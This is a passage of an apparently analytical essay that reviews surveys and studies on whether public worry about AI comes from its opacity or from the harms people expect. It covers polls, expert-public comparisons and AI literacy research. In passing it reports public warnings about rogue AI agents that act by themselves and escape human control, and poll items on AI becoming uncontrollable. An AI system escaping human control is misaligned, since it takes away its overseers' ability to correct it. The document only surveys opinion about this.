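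Averaging is only one reason the fit is so good. Participants rated risk, usefulness and value one after another, on similar scales, so a general good or bad feeling about a statement could affect all three ratings. Some of the statements also describe something clearly good or bad, such as misuse by criminals.

The results also seem to count against the idea that expected harm drives attitudes. If it did, people should worry less about an unlikely disaster than about an equally severe one they expect. But a statement's perceived likelihood had almost no correlation with its value (0.05) and no significant correlation with its perceived risk (0.15). For example, people thought AI was unlikely to administer justice, but they rated that prospect almost as risky as misuse by criminals, which they considered very likely.

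One explanation is that, when asked whether it is positive or negative that AI "destroys humanity", most people probably consider how bad that would be and ignore how likely it is. But this cannot fully explain the risk ratings. If people had rated only severity, human extinction should have scored far higher than AI deciding on loans, but the two scores were practically equal. People may have discounted extinction because they thought it unlikely, or a six-point scale may be too coarse to show the difference.

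The near-zero correlation between likelihood and value is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the list mixes good and bad outcomes. If people weigh outcomes by their probability, thinking an outcome more likely should make them feel worse about it if it is bad, such as AI destroying jobs, and better about it if it is good, such as AI improving health. These two effects can cancel out across the whole list. A fairer test would use only the bad outcomes. Among the 20 statements with the lowest value, likelihood and perceived risk have a correlation of 0.29, in the direction that expected harm predicts, but with so few statements the confidence interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.65.

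The result is clearer when comparing people instead of statements. Those who thought the statements more likely to come true also saw more risk in them, with a correlation of 0.21. This correlation is weak but in the expected direction, so likelihood seems to matter to how people judge the risks of AI, though it explains only a small part of those judgments. Benefit predicted value more strongly than risk did, and neither expected harm nor opacity covers benefit. Someone could view AI negatively mainly because it seems useless.

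### Control

The German survey barely measured views on opacity directly. The only closely related statement was that AI explains its decisions. People rated this as mildly positive but still slightly risky, and they placed a higher value on AI carrying out medical diagnoses (16.0). Brauner and colleagues also asked participants to choose the most important focus for governing AI. Human control and supervision came first with 45.3%, compared with 13.0% for transparency. However, participants could choose only one answer, and some who chose control may see transparency as a way to get it.

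*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski, 2020) comes closer to separating control from opacity. In autumn 2019, the researchers randomly assigned 891 people in Germany to think about AI in lending, hiring or medicine. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how threatening it would be for AI to do each of four kinds of task. In medicine, the tasks were detecting a disease, predicting its course, recommending a treatment and deciding on one. Each task had three differently worded questions, and the table shows their averages.

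| What the AI does | Lending | Hiring | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Predicts | 2.8 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Recommends | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Decides | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.8 |

Perceived threat rose by about one and a half points in medicine, and by about one point in lending and hiring, when the AI made the decision itself instead of recommending one. This is hard to explain if people mainly fear what they cannot understand, because an AI can be equally opaque in either role. Expected harm fits the result better, since a doctor can reject a bad recommendation. People may also object to a machine having the final say even if it makes no more mistakes than a doctor.

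Kieslich and colleagues did not ask how opaque the systems seemed, however, and people may want an explanation more from a machine that decides than from one that advises. Each participant also rated all four tasks, which may have encouraged them to draw distinctions they would not otherwise have made. The sample was not representative, as 82% had Germany's highest school-leaving certificate. Perceived threat also differs from concern, since people can find a lending algorithm threatening in principle but never worry about it because they do not need a loan.

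### Values and a general tendency to worry

All these studies compare ratings that the same person gave, so any trait that makes someone gloomy about technology in general could affect several ratings at once. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, tried to measure some of these traits. They surveyed 3,524 US adults in May 2021, before ChatGPT launched. Their outcomes were how much people thought AI would benefit them and society, and whether they supported using it, managing it carefully and having the government regulate it, but did not include concern.

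The researchers analysed the answers with a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions in which the outcome of one can be a predictor in another. In their model, people's backgrounds and values affect how much benefit they expect from AI, and all three affect their support for using, managing and regulating it. The four values were individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk and scepticism about technology. The full model explained 26% of the variation in perceived benefit to society and 24% of the variation in support for careful management. Without the direct effects of values, these figures fell to 11% and 9%. Perceived benefit strongly predicted support for using AI but was a much weaker predictor of support for managing or regulating it.

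So values matter, but some of this result is nearly circular. The questions about scepticism included whether "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable" and whether people worry about where it is leading. Somebody who agrees with both has more or less given their opinion of AI already. The model's arrows, which show what influences what, are also assumptions. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge that models with different arrows can fit the data equally well.

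The model does not include perceived risk or opacity. Opacity came up in only one of six short descriptions of AI uses, which mentioned that medical systems might make errors without doctors understanding why. The other five mentioned problems such as unemployment, hacking and an arms race. Public support was largely similar across the six uses, so mentioning opacity did not obviously reduce support. But the medical description combined opacity with errors and also included the benefit of earlier diagnosis, so it is a poor test of how opacity or errors alone affect support.

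A general tendency to worry shows up more clearly in Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, which does measure concern. They analysed answers that 5,255 US adults gave to the Pew Research Center in August 2024. Six questions asked how concerned people were about bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, reduced human connection and job loss. Three more covered excitement against concern, trust in AI to make important decisions, and regulation. The researchers used latent class analysis, which looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers, and settled on four groups:

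| Group | Share of adults | Typical answer to the six concern questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed, often "not too" or "not at all" concerned |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat" concerned |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very" concerned |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely" concerned |

On the six concern questions, the four groups look more like steps on one scale than the qualitatively different outlooks Rafe and colleagues describe. People who were very worried about one consequence of AI tended to be very worried about all of them. No group, for example, worried greatly about jobs and little about privacy. In the Extreme Alarm group, the probability of answering "extremely concerned" ranged from 74% for job loss to 94% for impersonation and misuse of personal information.

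None of the nine questions is about opacity, so the analysis could not have found a group of people who worry mainly because they do not understand AI. If Pew had asked about opacity, the Extreme Alarm group might well have said they were extremely concerned about it too. Worry about opacity would then correlate with worry about AI in general, but that would not show that opacity causes the other worries.

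People in the Extreme Alarm group were also more likely than those in the AI Ambivalent group to consider speeding, drunk driving and phone use while driving serious problems in their community. The differences were modest, at 0.16 to 0.26 points on a three-point scale for six driving hazards. Drunk driving is a familiar danger, so opacity can hardly explain why the same people worry more about both AI and driving hazards. Rafe and colleagues attribute the pattern to shared worldviews. It could also arise because some people worry more about everything, or because some tend to choose the strongest answer available.

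The Moderate Skeptics were the most inclined to think humans drive better than AI, ahead of the Extreme Alarm group, so the most alarmed group did not have the lowest opinion of AI's driving ability. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to trust, but trust does not explain it well, because the Extreme Alarm group was the most likely of the four to distrust AI with important decisions.

A survey that adds a question about opacity should also ask about hazards unrelated to AI. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a general tendency to worry for an effect of opacity or expected harm.

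## What people say worries them about AI

When Americans describe their worries about AI in their own words, they mostly name consequences, such as lost jobs or weaker thinking skills. Few mention not understanding how it works. This counts against opacity as the main source of public concern, but people rarely volunteer some worries that most of them report when a pollster asks.

### How worried people are

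Several organizations polled random samples of US adults in 2026, but not all of them measured concern. Pew Research Center did, though it asked people to weigh concern against excitement. Gallup and Bentley University asked whether AI does more harm than good, which is closer to expected harm (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Quinnipiac University asked the same question about people's day-to-day lives. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked what impact AI would have on the country over the next ten years. Roser cites an Ipsos poll about whether AI is good or bad for society. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll about the pace of development.

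| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Negative answer | Opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | June 22–28 | 3,488 | More concerned than excited: 52% | More excited than concerned: 9% |
| Gallup–Bentley | May 4–11 | 3,270 | More harm than good: 39% | More good than harm: 9% |
| Quinnipiac | March 19–23 | 1,397 | More harm than good in daily life: 55% | More good than harm: 34% |
| Annenberg | February 17–March 20 | 1,330 | Negative impact on the US: 42% | Positive impact: 17% |
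| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 | Developing too quickly: 64% | Too slowly: 8% |
| Ipsos | October 9–13 | 2,545 | Extremely bad for society: 17% | Extremely good: 2% |

The figures vary partly because the polls offered different answer choices. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Quinnipiac had no middle option, so more people had to pick a side. The Ipsos figures cover only the most extreme answers.

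Quinnipiac's March poll also measured concern separately from excitement. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* reports that 80% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited about it. Those figures total 115%, so at least 15% were both. Pew's 52% therefore understates how many Americans have some worry about AI, since it excludes the 37% who told Pew they were equally concerned and excited.

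### The harms people fear

Quinnipiac University polled Americans again for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30. The poll followed public warnings about rogue AI agents, systems that act by themselves and escape human control. 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

The 73% may not all expect a catastrophe. Someone who thinks human extinction is very unlikely can still reasonably worry about it, because a 0.1% chance of 8 billion deaths has the same expected harm as 8 million certain deaths.

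When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Opacity has less to do with misuse than with rogue agents. If a criminal clones someone's voice to defraud their parents, the tool is working as intended, and the fraud could succeed even if engineers understood every step of the computation. Developers might catch a rogue agent earlier if they could see inside the model.

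The distinction is imperfect, because developers who understood their models better could also block misuse more reliably. Respondents also had to pick one answer, so many of the 52% may worry about agents too.

Trust in the people who build AI is also low. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February, found that about six in ten were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

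Distrust can make people expect more harm, much as opacity can. People might doubt a company's stated failure rate because nobody can check it, or because they think the company is lying. Explaining how the system works could ease the first doubt but would do little for the second, especially if the explanation came from the same company.

People seem to want outside checks. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. When it offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. These answers fit the mediated hypothesis, in which opacity makes people expect more harm, but they fit distrust of companies equally well.

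### Reasons in people's own words

In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 330 Americans to write down their fears and hopes about AI. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and matched the sample to the US population on age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning. Participants wrote their answers before seeing the views of 100 prominent people in AI, so those views could not influence the answers.

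The researchers used software to group sentences from the answers by meaning, then removed duplicates, which left 86 distinct fears. Two of the researchers sorted these into themes, which they developed from the answers instead of a prepared list. They kept only themes with input from at least ten participants.

The 12 remaining themes received 493 mentions. Lack of transparency in AI decision-making had 27, or

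27 / 493 = 5.5%.

Participants mentioned reduced employment 144 times (29%), irresponsible use of AI by countries or businesses 66 times (13%), misinformation 55 times (11%) and AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times (10%). Transparency came sixth with 27 mentions, just ahead of bias with 26. If each of the 27 mentions came from a different person, about 8% of participants raised transparency.

These counts depend on how the researchers divided answers into themes. Some people may fear losing control of AI because nobody understands it, and the researchers could have counted their answers under control instead of transparency. Even if that were true of all 49 mentions of control, the two themes together would make up only 15% of the total. The cut-off of ten participants also removed the rarest fears from the total, so the 5.5% for transparency is, if anything, slightly too high.

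However, the participants may not have been typical. They averaged 0.8 on a scale from −10 to 10, where positive scores mean more hope than fear. That average is hard to reconcile with national polls in which negative views clearly outnumber positive ones, although the questions were different.

Pew put an open-ended question to a more representative sample. In June 2025 it surveyed 5,023 adults, and Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, found that 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. Pew then asked 1,515 of the people who gave these ratings for their main reason. Pew Research Center (2025) published the full list of categories it used to sort their answers. The largest were:

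| Main reason for rating the risks of AI as high | Share |
|---|---|
| It erodes human abilities and connections | 27% |
| It makes information less accurate | 18% |
| Humans may not be able to control it | 17% |
| People will use it for bad purposes, such as scams and hacking | 11% |
| It will cost jobs | 9% |
| They do not trust AI or technology companies | 9% |
| It threatens safety, privacy or cybersecurity | 5% |
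| They gave no answer | 16% |

Pew had no category for not understanding how AI works. The closest were "AI is unproven, don't trust it" (6%), which is part of the distrust category, and "unknown interaction with AI" (2%). Together these come to at most 8%, since some people gave more than one reason.

Assuming that opacity also lies behind every worry about control (17%), AI mistakes (3%) and the data that AI systems use (1%) raises the maximum to 29%. Another 10% gave reasons that Pew classed as "other" or "unclear", and a few of these may also have been about opacity. Most of the remaining reasons would hold even if everyone understood the technology. For example, a student who lets a chatbot write every essay will learn less whether or not researchers can explain how the chatbot works.

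It is often hard to tell whether an answer about control is also about opacity. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* quotes a man in his sixties who expected AI to "outpace our ability to anticipate outcomes". His answer seems to fit the mediated hypothesis, but he mainly blamed society for being too slow to regulate AI and did not mention how the technology works.

Pew's question was also more likely to draw answers about harm, because people asked why a risk is high will naturally describe what could go wrong. They would more naturally say "I don't understand it" if asked why AI makes them uneasy.

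### What people do not volunteer

People can share a worry without raising it unprompted. Only 9% of those who explained their high risk ratings to Pew mentioned AI taking over, yet 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned about a threat to human survival. The two polls were over a year apart and asked about different things, but those differences can hardly explain such a large gap. Hearing a pollster name a specific danger probably brings it to mind, and it is easy to answer "somewhat concerned".

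The same could be true of opacity. If Quinnipiac had asked how concerned people were that nobody fully understands how AI works, a majority might have said they were at least somewhat concerned. The 5.5% in the study by Moreira and colleagues therefore measures how often opacity comes to mind, not how many people care about it. Still, participants had the same chance to mention every fear, and they mentioned job loss more than five times as often as opacity.

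Multiple-choice questions could help, but they often leave opacity out. Gottfried and colleagues, for example, asked people who do not use chatbots about five possible reasons for not using them: lack of interest, privacy, accuracy, not knowing how to use them and fear of being judged. Six in ten said lack of interest was a major reason, while fewer than a third said the same of not knowing how. Not knowing how to use a chatbot is different from not knowing how it works, and the question was about why people do not use AI rather than why they worry about it.

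### When transparency is on the list

Many people choose transparency when pollsters offer it as an option. In spring 2024, Gallup and Bentley University asked 5,835 adults which actions by businesses would most reduce their concerns about AI. According to Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, 57% chose transparency about how businesses use AI, and no other action got more than 34%.

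But this kind of transparency need not involve explaining the technology. A bank could tell every applicant that it uses AI to screen loans without saying how the AI reaches its decisions. Gallup concluded that businesses might gain more from being open than from educating people about AI. The popularity of a remedy also doesn't show why people are worried. A nervous passenger may want the pilot to explain the turbulence because they are afraid of a crash.

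In the same survey, Gallup asked how concerned people were about AI in six uses. The share with at least some concern was highest for hiring decisions (85%), driving (83%) and medical advice (80%), and lowest for help with homework (about two-thirds). A chatbot that helps with homework may well be harder to explain than a program that filters job applications, but its mistakes usually do less damage. This order fits worry about harm better than worry about opacity. However, Gallup did not ask how opaque each use seemed, and people may find chatbots less mysterious because they have tried them.

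Many people also want to know *whether* something involves AI. Kennedy and colleagues found that 76% of Americans thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether a person or an AI made a picture, video or text, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could. Among people who rated the risks of AI as high, 11% gave this kind of confusion, including confusion caused by deepfakes, as a reason. This is a real form of ignorance, but a reliable label would fix it, whereas even a perfect explanation of how image generators work would not help someone decide whether a particular photograph is real.

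Transparency is an ambiguous word in a poll. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that Americans want safety, transparency and accountability to guide AI research. A respondent who favors transparency might want companies to publish their safety tests, label their products or explain their models.

Some objections to AI seem to have little to do with either opacity or harm. Kennedy and colleagues found that 73% of Americans thought AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, while 12% said the same of weather forecasting. Most people could not explain how an AI does either, so opacity seems unlikely to explain the difference. They may fear bad religious advice more than a bad forecast, but many probably think religion is a matter for humans. However, the question measured whether people accept AI, not how much it worries them.

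### Familiarity grew, but concern did not fall

If people feared AI mainly because it was unfamiliar, their concern should have fallen as they got used to it. The table combines Pew Research Center's yearly figures on concern with the awareness figures from its *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026).

| Year | Had heard or read a lot about AI | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 37% |
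| 2022 | 26% | 38% |
| 2023 | 33% | 52% |
| 2024 | 40% | 51% |
| 2025 | 47% | 50% |
| 2026 | 48% | 52% |

Concern jumped by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, then stayed almost level while the share of people who had heard a lot about AI rose by another 15 points, so concern did not rise steadily with awareness. A slight change in Pew's wording after 2021 cannot explain the jump, because Pew had already dropped the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" by December 2022, when concern was still only 38%.

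These figures are strong evidence against the idea that concern will fade as people hear more about AI. They are weaker evidence against opacity as a cause of concern, because people can hear more about AI without understanding it better. People may even have come to see AI as more opaque after learning from the news that its developers cannot fully explain it.

People may also have been judging quite different technologies in 2021 and 2026. ChatGPT did not exist when Pew first asked about concern in 2021. In 2026, when Pew asked what technology first came to mind when people thought of AI, the most common answer was chatbots (29%).

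The timing of the jump suggests other causes. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than two weeks before Pew's December 2022 survey. Over the following months, millions of people saw for themselves what it could do, and well-known researchers and executives warned that AI might cause human extinction. Both could have made people expect more harm. The warnings could also have made AI seem harder to understand or control, and the yearly figures cannot separate these effects.

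The evidence about jobs is better. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans who told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% to 71%. Overall concern hardly changed over those two years, but there were large differences between age groups.

| Age | Change in share expecting fewer jobs | Change in share more concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
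| 18–29 | +12 points | +16 points |
| 30–49 | +8 points | +4 points |
| 50–64 | +3 points | −9 points |
| 65 and over | +5 points | 0 points |

The more a group's expectation of job losses grew, the more its concern grew. This fits the idea that expected harm drives concern, but with only four groups, the rankings by these two increases would match by chance about one time in 24. Young people may also have become gloomier about AI for some other reason and so answered both questions more negatively.

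Lack of awareness is unlikely to explain the rise in concern among young adults. Kennedy and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2025, the share of under-30s who had heard a lot about AI rose from a third to 62%, and the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 29% to 47%. Among people aged 65 and over, awareness grew by only 13 points and concern by 11.

In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024. In Bentley-Gallup's *Public Desire for Businesses to Speak Out Hits New Low*, Stephanie Marken of Gallup linked the decline to growing familiarity with AI. The figure stayed at 31% in 2025 but rose to 39% in 2026, even though the share who called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI had grown from 64% to 70% since 2024.

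Between 2025 and 2026, the share of people who thought AI would reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years also rose, from 73% to 79%. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, which Gallup found had risen from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, fell to 27% in 2026.

Public concern about AI has grown even as more people use it. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that between Quinnipiac's polls of April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults who use AI tools for research rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% to 55%. Without data that follow the same individuals, it is unclear whether the new users or other people became more worried.

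News of incidents may also raise concern, especially if people treat an accident with a poorly understood technology as a sign of worse to come (its "signal value"). Quinnipiac's two 2026 polls show little evidence of this. The share who expected more harm than good was 55% in March and 53% in September, after the warnings about rogue agents. Views on the pace of development also look stable. About two-thirds of Americans told Pew in February that AI was advancing too quickly, and 64% told AP-NORC much the same in late September.

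This does not rule out an effect on other kinds of concern. Someone who reads about a rogue AI agent may worry more about the future of humanity without expecting AI to do more harm in their own daily life.

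## Whether people who know more about AI worry less

People who know more about AI tend to fear it a little less and see less risk in it, as the opacity explanation predicts. But most of the differences are small, and it is hard to tell whether knowledge causes them. National polls cannot settle this, because people can hear a lot about AI without understanding it, so several researchers have instead compared people who differ in what they know.

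### What it means to know about AI

Researchers can measure how well people know AI in at least three ways. They can give people a test, which measures AI literacy. They can ask people to rate their own knowledge, which measures subjective understanding. Or they can ask how often people use AI.

Measures of AI use, factual knowledge and self-rated knowledge can give different results. Someone can use a chatbot every day without knowing that it works by predicting the next word. A high self-rating may reflect confidence more than knowledge, and confident people may worry less about everything.

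People's ratings of their own understanding of AI should reflect perceived opacity better than test scores do, because perceived opacity is a feeling. A computer scientist could get a perfect score and still find AI opaque. Test scores better measure lay ignorance, the part of the problem that education could fix. Clearer Thinking, an organization that studies psychology and decision-making, found no link between self-rated knowledge and attitudes to AI, but the results for tested knowledge are more complicated.

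### Less knowledge, more enthusiasm and more fear

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that people who know less about AI are usually more receptive to it, meaning more inclined to use it. When they asked 301 people online, 64% predicted the opposite, that those who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company would have aimed new AI products at customers who know more about AI.

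They first compared 27 countries. Their measure of literacy was an index of AI talent that combines job titles, coursework and programming activity. For receptivity, they took a 2021 Ipsos poll and averaged the shares of people who agreed with four statements, such as that AI products make their lives easier. Receptivity fell by 8.80 percentage points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the talent score, so a country with twice the talent score had a receptivity about

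8.80 × ln 2 = 6.1

points lower. Adjusting for income, education and life expectancy, as combined in the United Nations' Human Development Index, reduced the difference to 3.6 points.

This is weak evidence about individuals. The index mostly measures a country's supply of specialists, and a country can have many AI engineers and a poorly informed public. And someone who dreads AI could agree with one of the four statements, that AI would profoundly change their daily life within a few years.

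The six further studies compared individuals, using tests of 17 or 25 questions:

| Participants | Number | Measure of receptivity | Change per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 234 | Willingness to use a chatbot for writing assignments (1–5) | −0.05 |
| Online workers | 401 | Use of AI tools in the past six months (1–5) | −0.09 |
| US adults | 1,006 | Preference for AI over a human in five tasks (1–7) | −0.10 |
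| Online panel | 1,000 | General readiness to adopt AI (1–7) | −0.04 |
| Online workers | 1,099 | Preference for AI over a human in 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 |
| Consumer panel | 1,006 | Preference for AI in tasks that seem to need human qualities (1–7) | −0.12 |
| | | Preference for AI in other tasks (1–7) | +0.08 |

Tully and colleagues think people who know less about AI are more receptive to it because it seems magical to them. Someone who doesn't know how a program can judge whether a joke is funny may feel awe, while someone who knows about pattern matching is less impressed. The final study supports this explanation. One group considered tasks that seem more human, such as writing an opinion piece, and the other considered tasks from the same fields that seem less human, such as checking facts. Compared with people who knew less about AI, those who knew more were less keen on using it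 for the first kind of task but keener on using it for the second.

Careless answers could produce some of this pattern, since people who click at random get low test scores and tend to score near the middle of every scale. In the student study, 42% of participants failed an attention check. But the result remained significant without them, and the later studies excluded people who failed such checks, so carelessness probably does not explain the whole pattern.

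The study of 1,000 people in the online panel measured concern as well as receptivity. Participants rated how much they feared that AI would make people lose their humanity, turn against them, make them obsolete or stop them connecting with each other. Those who scored lower on knowledge of AI were more afraid, even though they were more ready to adopt it. They also rated AI as less capable, so they were not simply more positive about it.

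On fear, then, the result goes in the direction that the opacity explanation predicts, but the effect is tiny. Each extra correct answer went with 0.09 points less fear on a seven-point scale, so a person whose score was one standard deviation (2.28 answers) higher was only about 0.2 points less afraid. The reported test statistic, *t* = −3.56 with 998 degrees of freedom, implies a correlation of

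−3.56 / √(3.56² + 998) = −0.11.

Literacy and fear therefore share about 1.3% of their variation. Nearly all the differences in how much people fear AI must come from something other than their knowledge of it, or from knowledge that the 17 questions did not measure.

The questions about magic measure something closer to perceived opacity than the test does. One was whether AI, if people could see how it works, "would look like a magic show". People who found AI more magical were more receptive to it, which suggests that mystery can attract people as well as frighten them. The article does not report whether those people were also more afraid, which would test the opacity explanation more directly.

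### Experts see less risk, but not everywhere

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) gave the same 71 statements about the next ten years of AI to 119 academic AI experts and compared their responses with those of the 1,100 members of the German public described earlier. The comparison, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, appeared in a journal in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*.

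Respondents rated the risk that AI developments posed to them personally on a scale from −100 to 100. Experts averaged 19.3 and the public 34.7, a gap of about half a standard deviation of people's average ratings. Experts also saw more benefit (15.3 against −5.2) and thought the developments were more likely to happen.

If understanding how AI works were generally calming, experts should see less risk almost everywhere. The ratings of individual statements are more mixed:

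| In ten years, AI … | Risk: experts | Risk: public | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| independently drives cars | −11.1 | 36.1 | 60.2 | 68.9 |
| is more intelligent than humans | 15.7 | 49.0 | −5.9 | 17.6 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 43.9 | 57.2 | −24.2 | 18.1 |
| destroys humanity | 30.7 | 42.3 | −76.0 | −19.8 |
| supervises our private life | 64.7 | 67.1 | 61.1 | 55.6 |
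| divides society | 58.3 | 46.7 | 43.8 | 42.4 |
| knows everything about me | 74.4 | 60.8 | 34.6 | 43.8 |

Experts were much less worried than the public by the idea of driverless cars, and they thought AI less likely to escape human control. But they rated surveillance about as risky as the public did, and social division somewhat riskier. This fits the view that knowledge changes which harms people expect, but not the simpler view that people stop worrying once AI is less mysterious to them.

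The individual rows are noisy, because each expert rated only 15 statements, leaving about 25 expert ratings for each one. Single ratings had a standard deviation of about 63 points, so the margin of error for an expert average is roughly

1.96 × 63 / √25 = 25 points.

The 47-point gap for driverless cars is too large to be chance, but the 14-point gap for "knows everything about me" could be. The ratings predate the 2026 warnings about rogue agents, which may have changed what experts expect.

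Other comparisons differ on the direction of the effect. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. Those people also tended to be more educated and more interested in politics, so they may be more critical of new technology in general.

### Journalists who know more see opportunity, not less threat

The clearest evidence that knowledge can raise hopes without reducing fears comes from a survey of British journalists. In *Is Fear Born of Ignorance?*, Sabus, Thurman and Thäsler-Kordonouri (2025) questioned 1,004 of them in autumn 2024. The journalists correctly answered an average of 3.4 out of six questions testing their knowledge of AI. On separate five-point scales, they rated AI 2.69 on average as an opportunity for journalism and 3.81 as a threat.

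Measuring opportunity and threat on separate scales matters because a person can see AI as both. Journalists who scored higher on the knowledge test saw more opportunity (standardized coefficient 0.165), but their scores had no significant link with how much threat they saw. Journalists who thought their main employer had integrated AI more fully saw more opportunity (0.316) and less threat (−0.159), and perceived integration was the only factor significantly linked with threat.

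The lack of a significant link between knowledge and threat does not prove that knowledge has no effect. Judging by the precision of the newsroom estimate, a coefficient weaker than about −0.08 would not have reached significance. But the brevity of the test is not a convincing explanation, because the same six questions detected the link between knowledge and opportunity.

Newsroom use may be linked to lower perceived threat because journalists who work alongside AI have found that it does less damage than they feared. That experience would lower the harm they expect, even if they didn't understand how the software works. The link could also arise because worried journalists resisted AI in their newsrooms or moved to employers that used it less. Knowledge, newsroom use and an open personality together explained only about 3% of the variation in perceived threat.

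After accounting for perceived opportunity, age and gender, Sabus and colleagues found that seeing AI as a threat did not predict how often journalists used it for work. In the study by Tully and colleagues that measured fear, people with lower test scores were more willing to adopt AI and also more afraid of it. Someone's willingness to use AI therefore does not mean they are not worried about it.

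### Using AI and worrying about it

Americans who have used AI are somewhat less concerned than those who have not. For *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024 and asked how worried they were about eight possible outcomes, from faked election recordings to robots that care for the elderly. Worry averaged 4.45 on a seven-point scale. People who had used a writing tool such as ChatGPT scored 0.26 points lower than non-users with similar backgrounds and similar views on science and innovation.

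The same people supported the further development of AI much more strongly, by 0.86 points on another seven-point scale. Experience was therefore associated more strongly with support than with concern. The small difference in concern may partly arise because people who worry about AI avoid using it.

More exposure does not always go with less worry. *Factors Shaping Public Perception of the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Banerjee, 2026), a paper in a journal for high-school research, analysed answers from 1,074 adults in the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. It examined how worried they were that AI and other machines would take over many human jobs within ten years, and 69% were very or somewhat worried.

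Each step up a six-point scale of internet use multiplied the odds of worry by 1.26. Someone with a 69% chance of being worried has odds of 69 / 31 = 2.2, so one step would raise the chance to about 74%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the multiplier from 1.02 to 1.54. Heavy internet users may worry more because they see more news about AI and jobs.

Neither years of schooling nor self-rated skill at learning software was significantly linked to this worry. These are only rough stand-ins for knowledge of AI, which the survey did not test. But the lack of a link is what the harm-only hypothesis predicts, since a program that can do an accountant's job threatens her income whether or not she understands how it works.

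Banerjee recommends building trust in AI, partly because people who would be comfortable in a driverless car were less worried about jobs. Among those who rated their comfort from 0 to 2 out of 10, 77% were worried, compared with 59% of those who rated it 6 or higher. But comfort with driverless cars is itself an attitude to AI, so a general liking for technology could produce both answers. In that case, making people more comfortable in driverless cars would not reduce their worries about work.

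### Why these comparisons can mislead

Experts differ from the public in gender and age as well as knowledge. In the comparison by Brauner and colleagues, 78% of the experts were men, compared with 48% of the public, and the experts' median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. The researchers did not adjust the gap in perceived risk for either difference. Gender alone could matter, because Palm and colleagues found women 0.27 points more concerned than men, a difference as large as that between users and non-users.

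Higher income may not explain why experts worry less about AI. Experts probably earn more than average and may feel better able to cope if AI disrupts the economy, but in the survey by Palm and colleagues, people with higher incomes were slightly more concerned about AI. The source of the income may matter more, because an expert whose career depends on AI has a reason to think well of it.

Self-selection could create a large gap even if knowledge had no effect at all. Suppose that 1,000 people are relaxed about AI and another 1,000 are worried. If 10% of the relaxed people and 2% of the worried people go on to study it, there will be 100 relaxed experts and 20 worried ones. The share of experts who are relaxed will be

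100 / 120 = 83%,

compared with 900 / 1,880 = 48% of everyone else. Nobody in this example changed their mind because of what they learned.

The experts who answered the survey may also be unusual among experts. Brauner and colleagues started with their own academic networks and people who had recently published on AI. They invited about 450 people, and their final sample was 119. Experts with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply, though it is hard to say which way that would shift the results.

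Selection can also hide a calming effect of knowledge. If worry leads people to read more about AI, those who know more will tend to be more worried, even if each article reassures them a little. Interest in AI causes a similar problem, because interested people learn more about both its promise and its dangers. Statistical controls help only when researchers have measured the relevant factors, and few surveys ask people why they first learned about AI.

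### Following the same people over time

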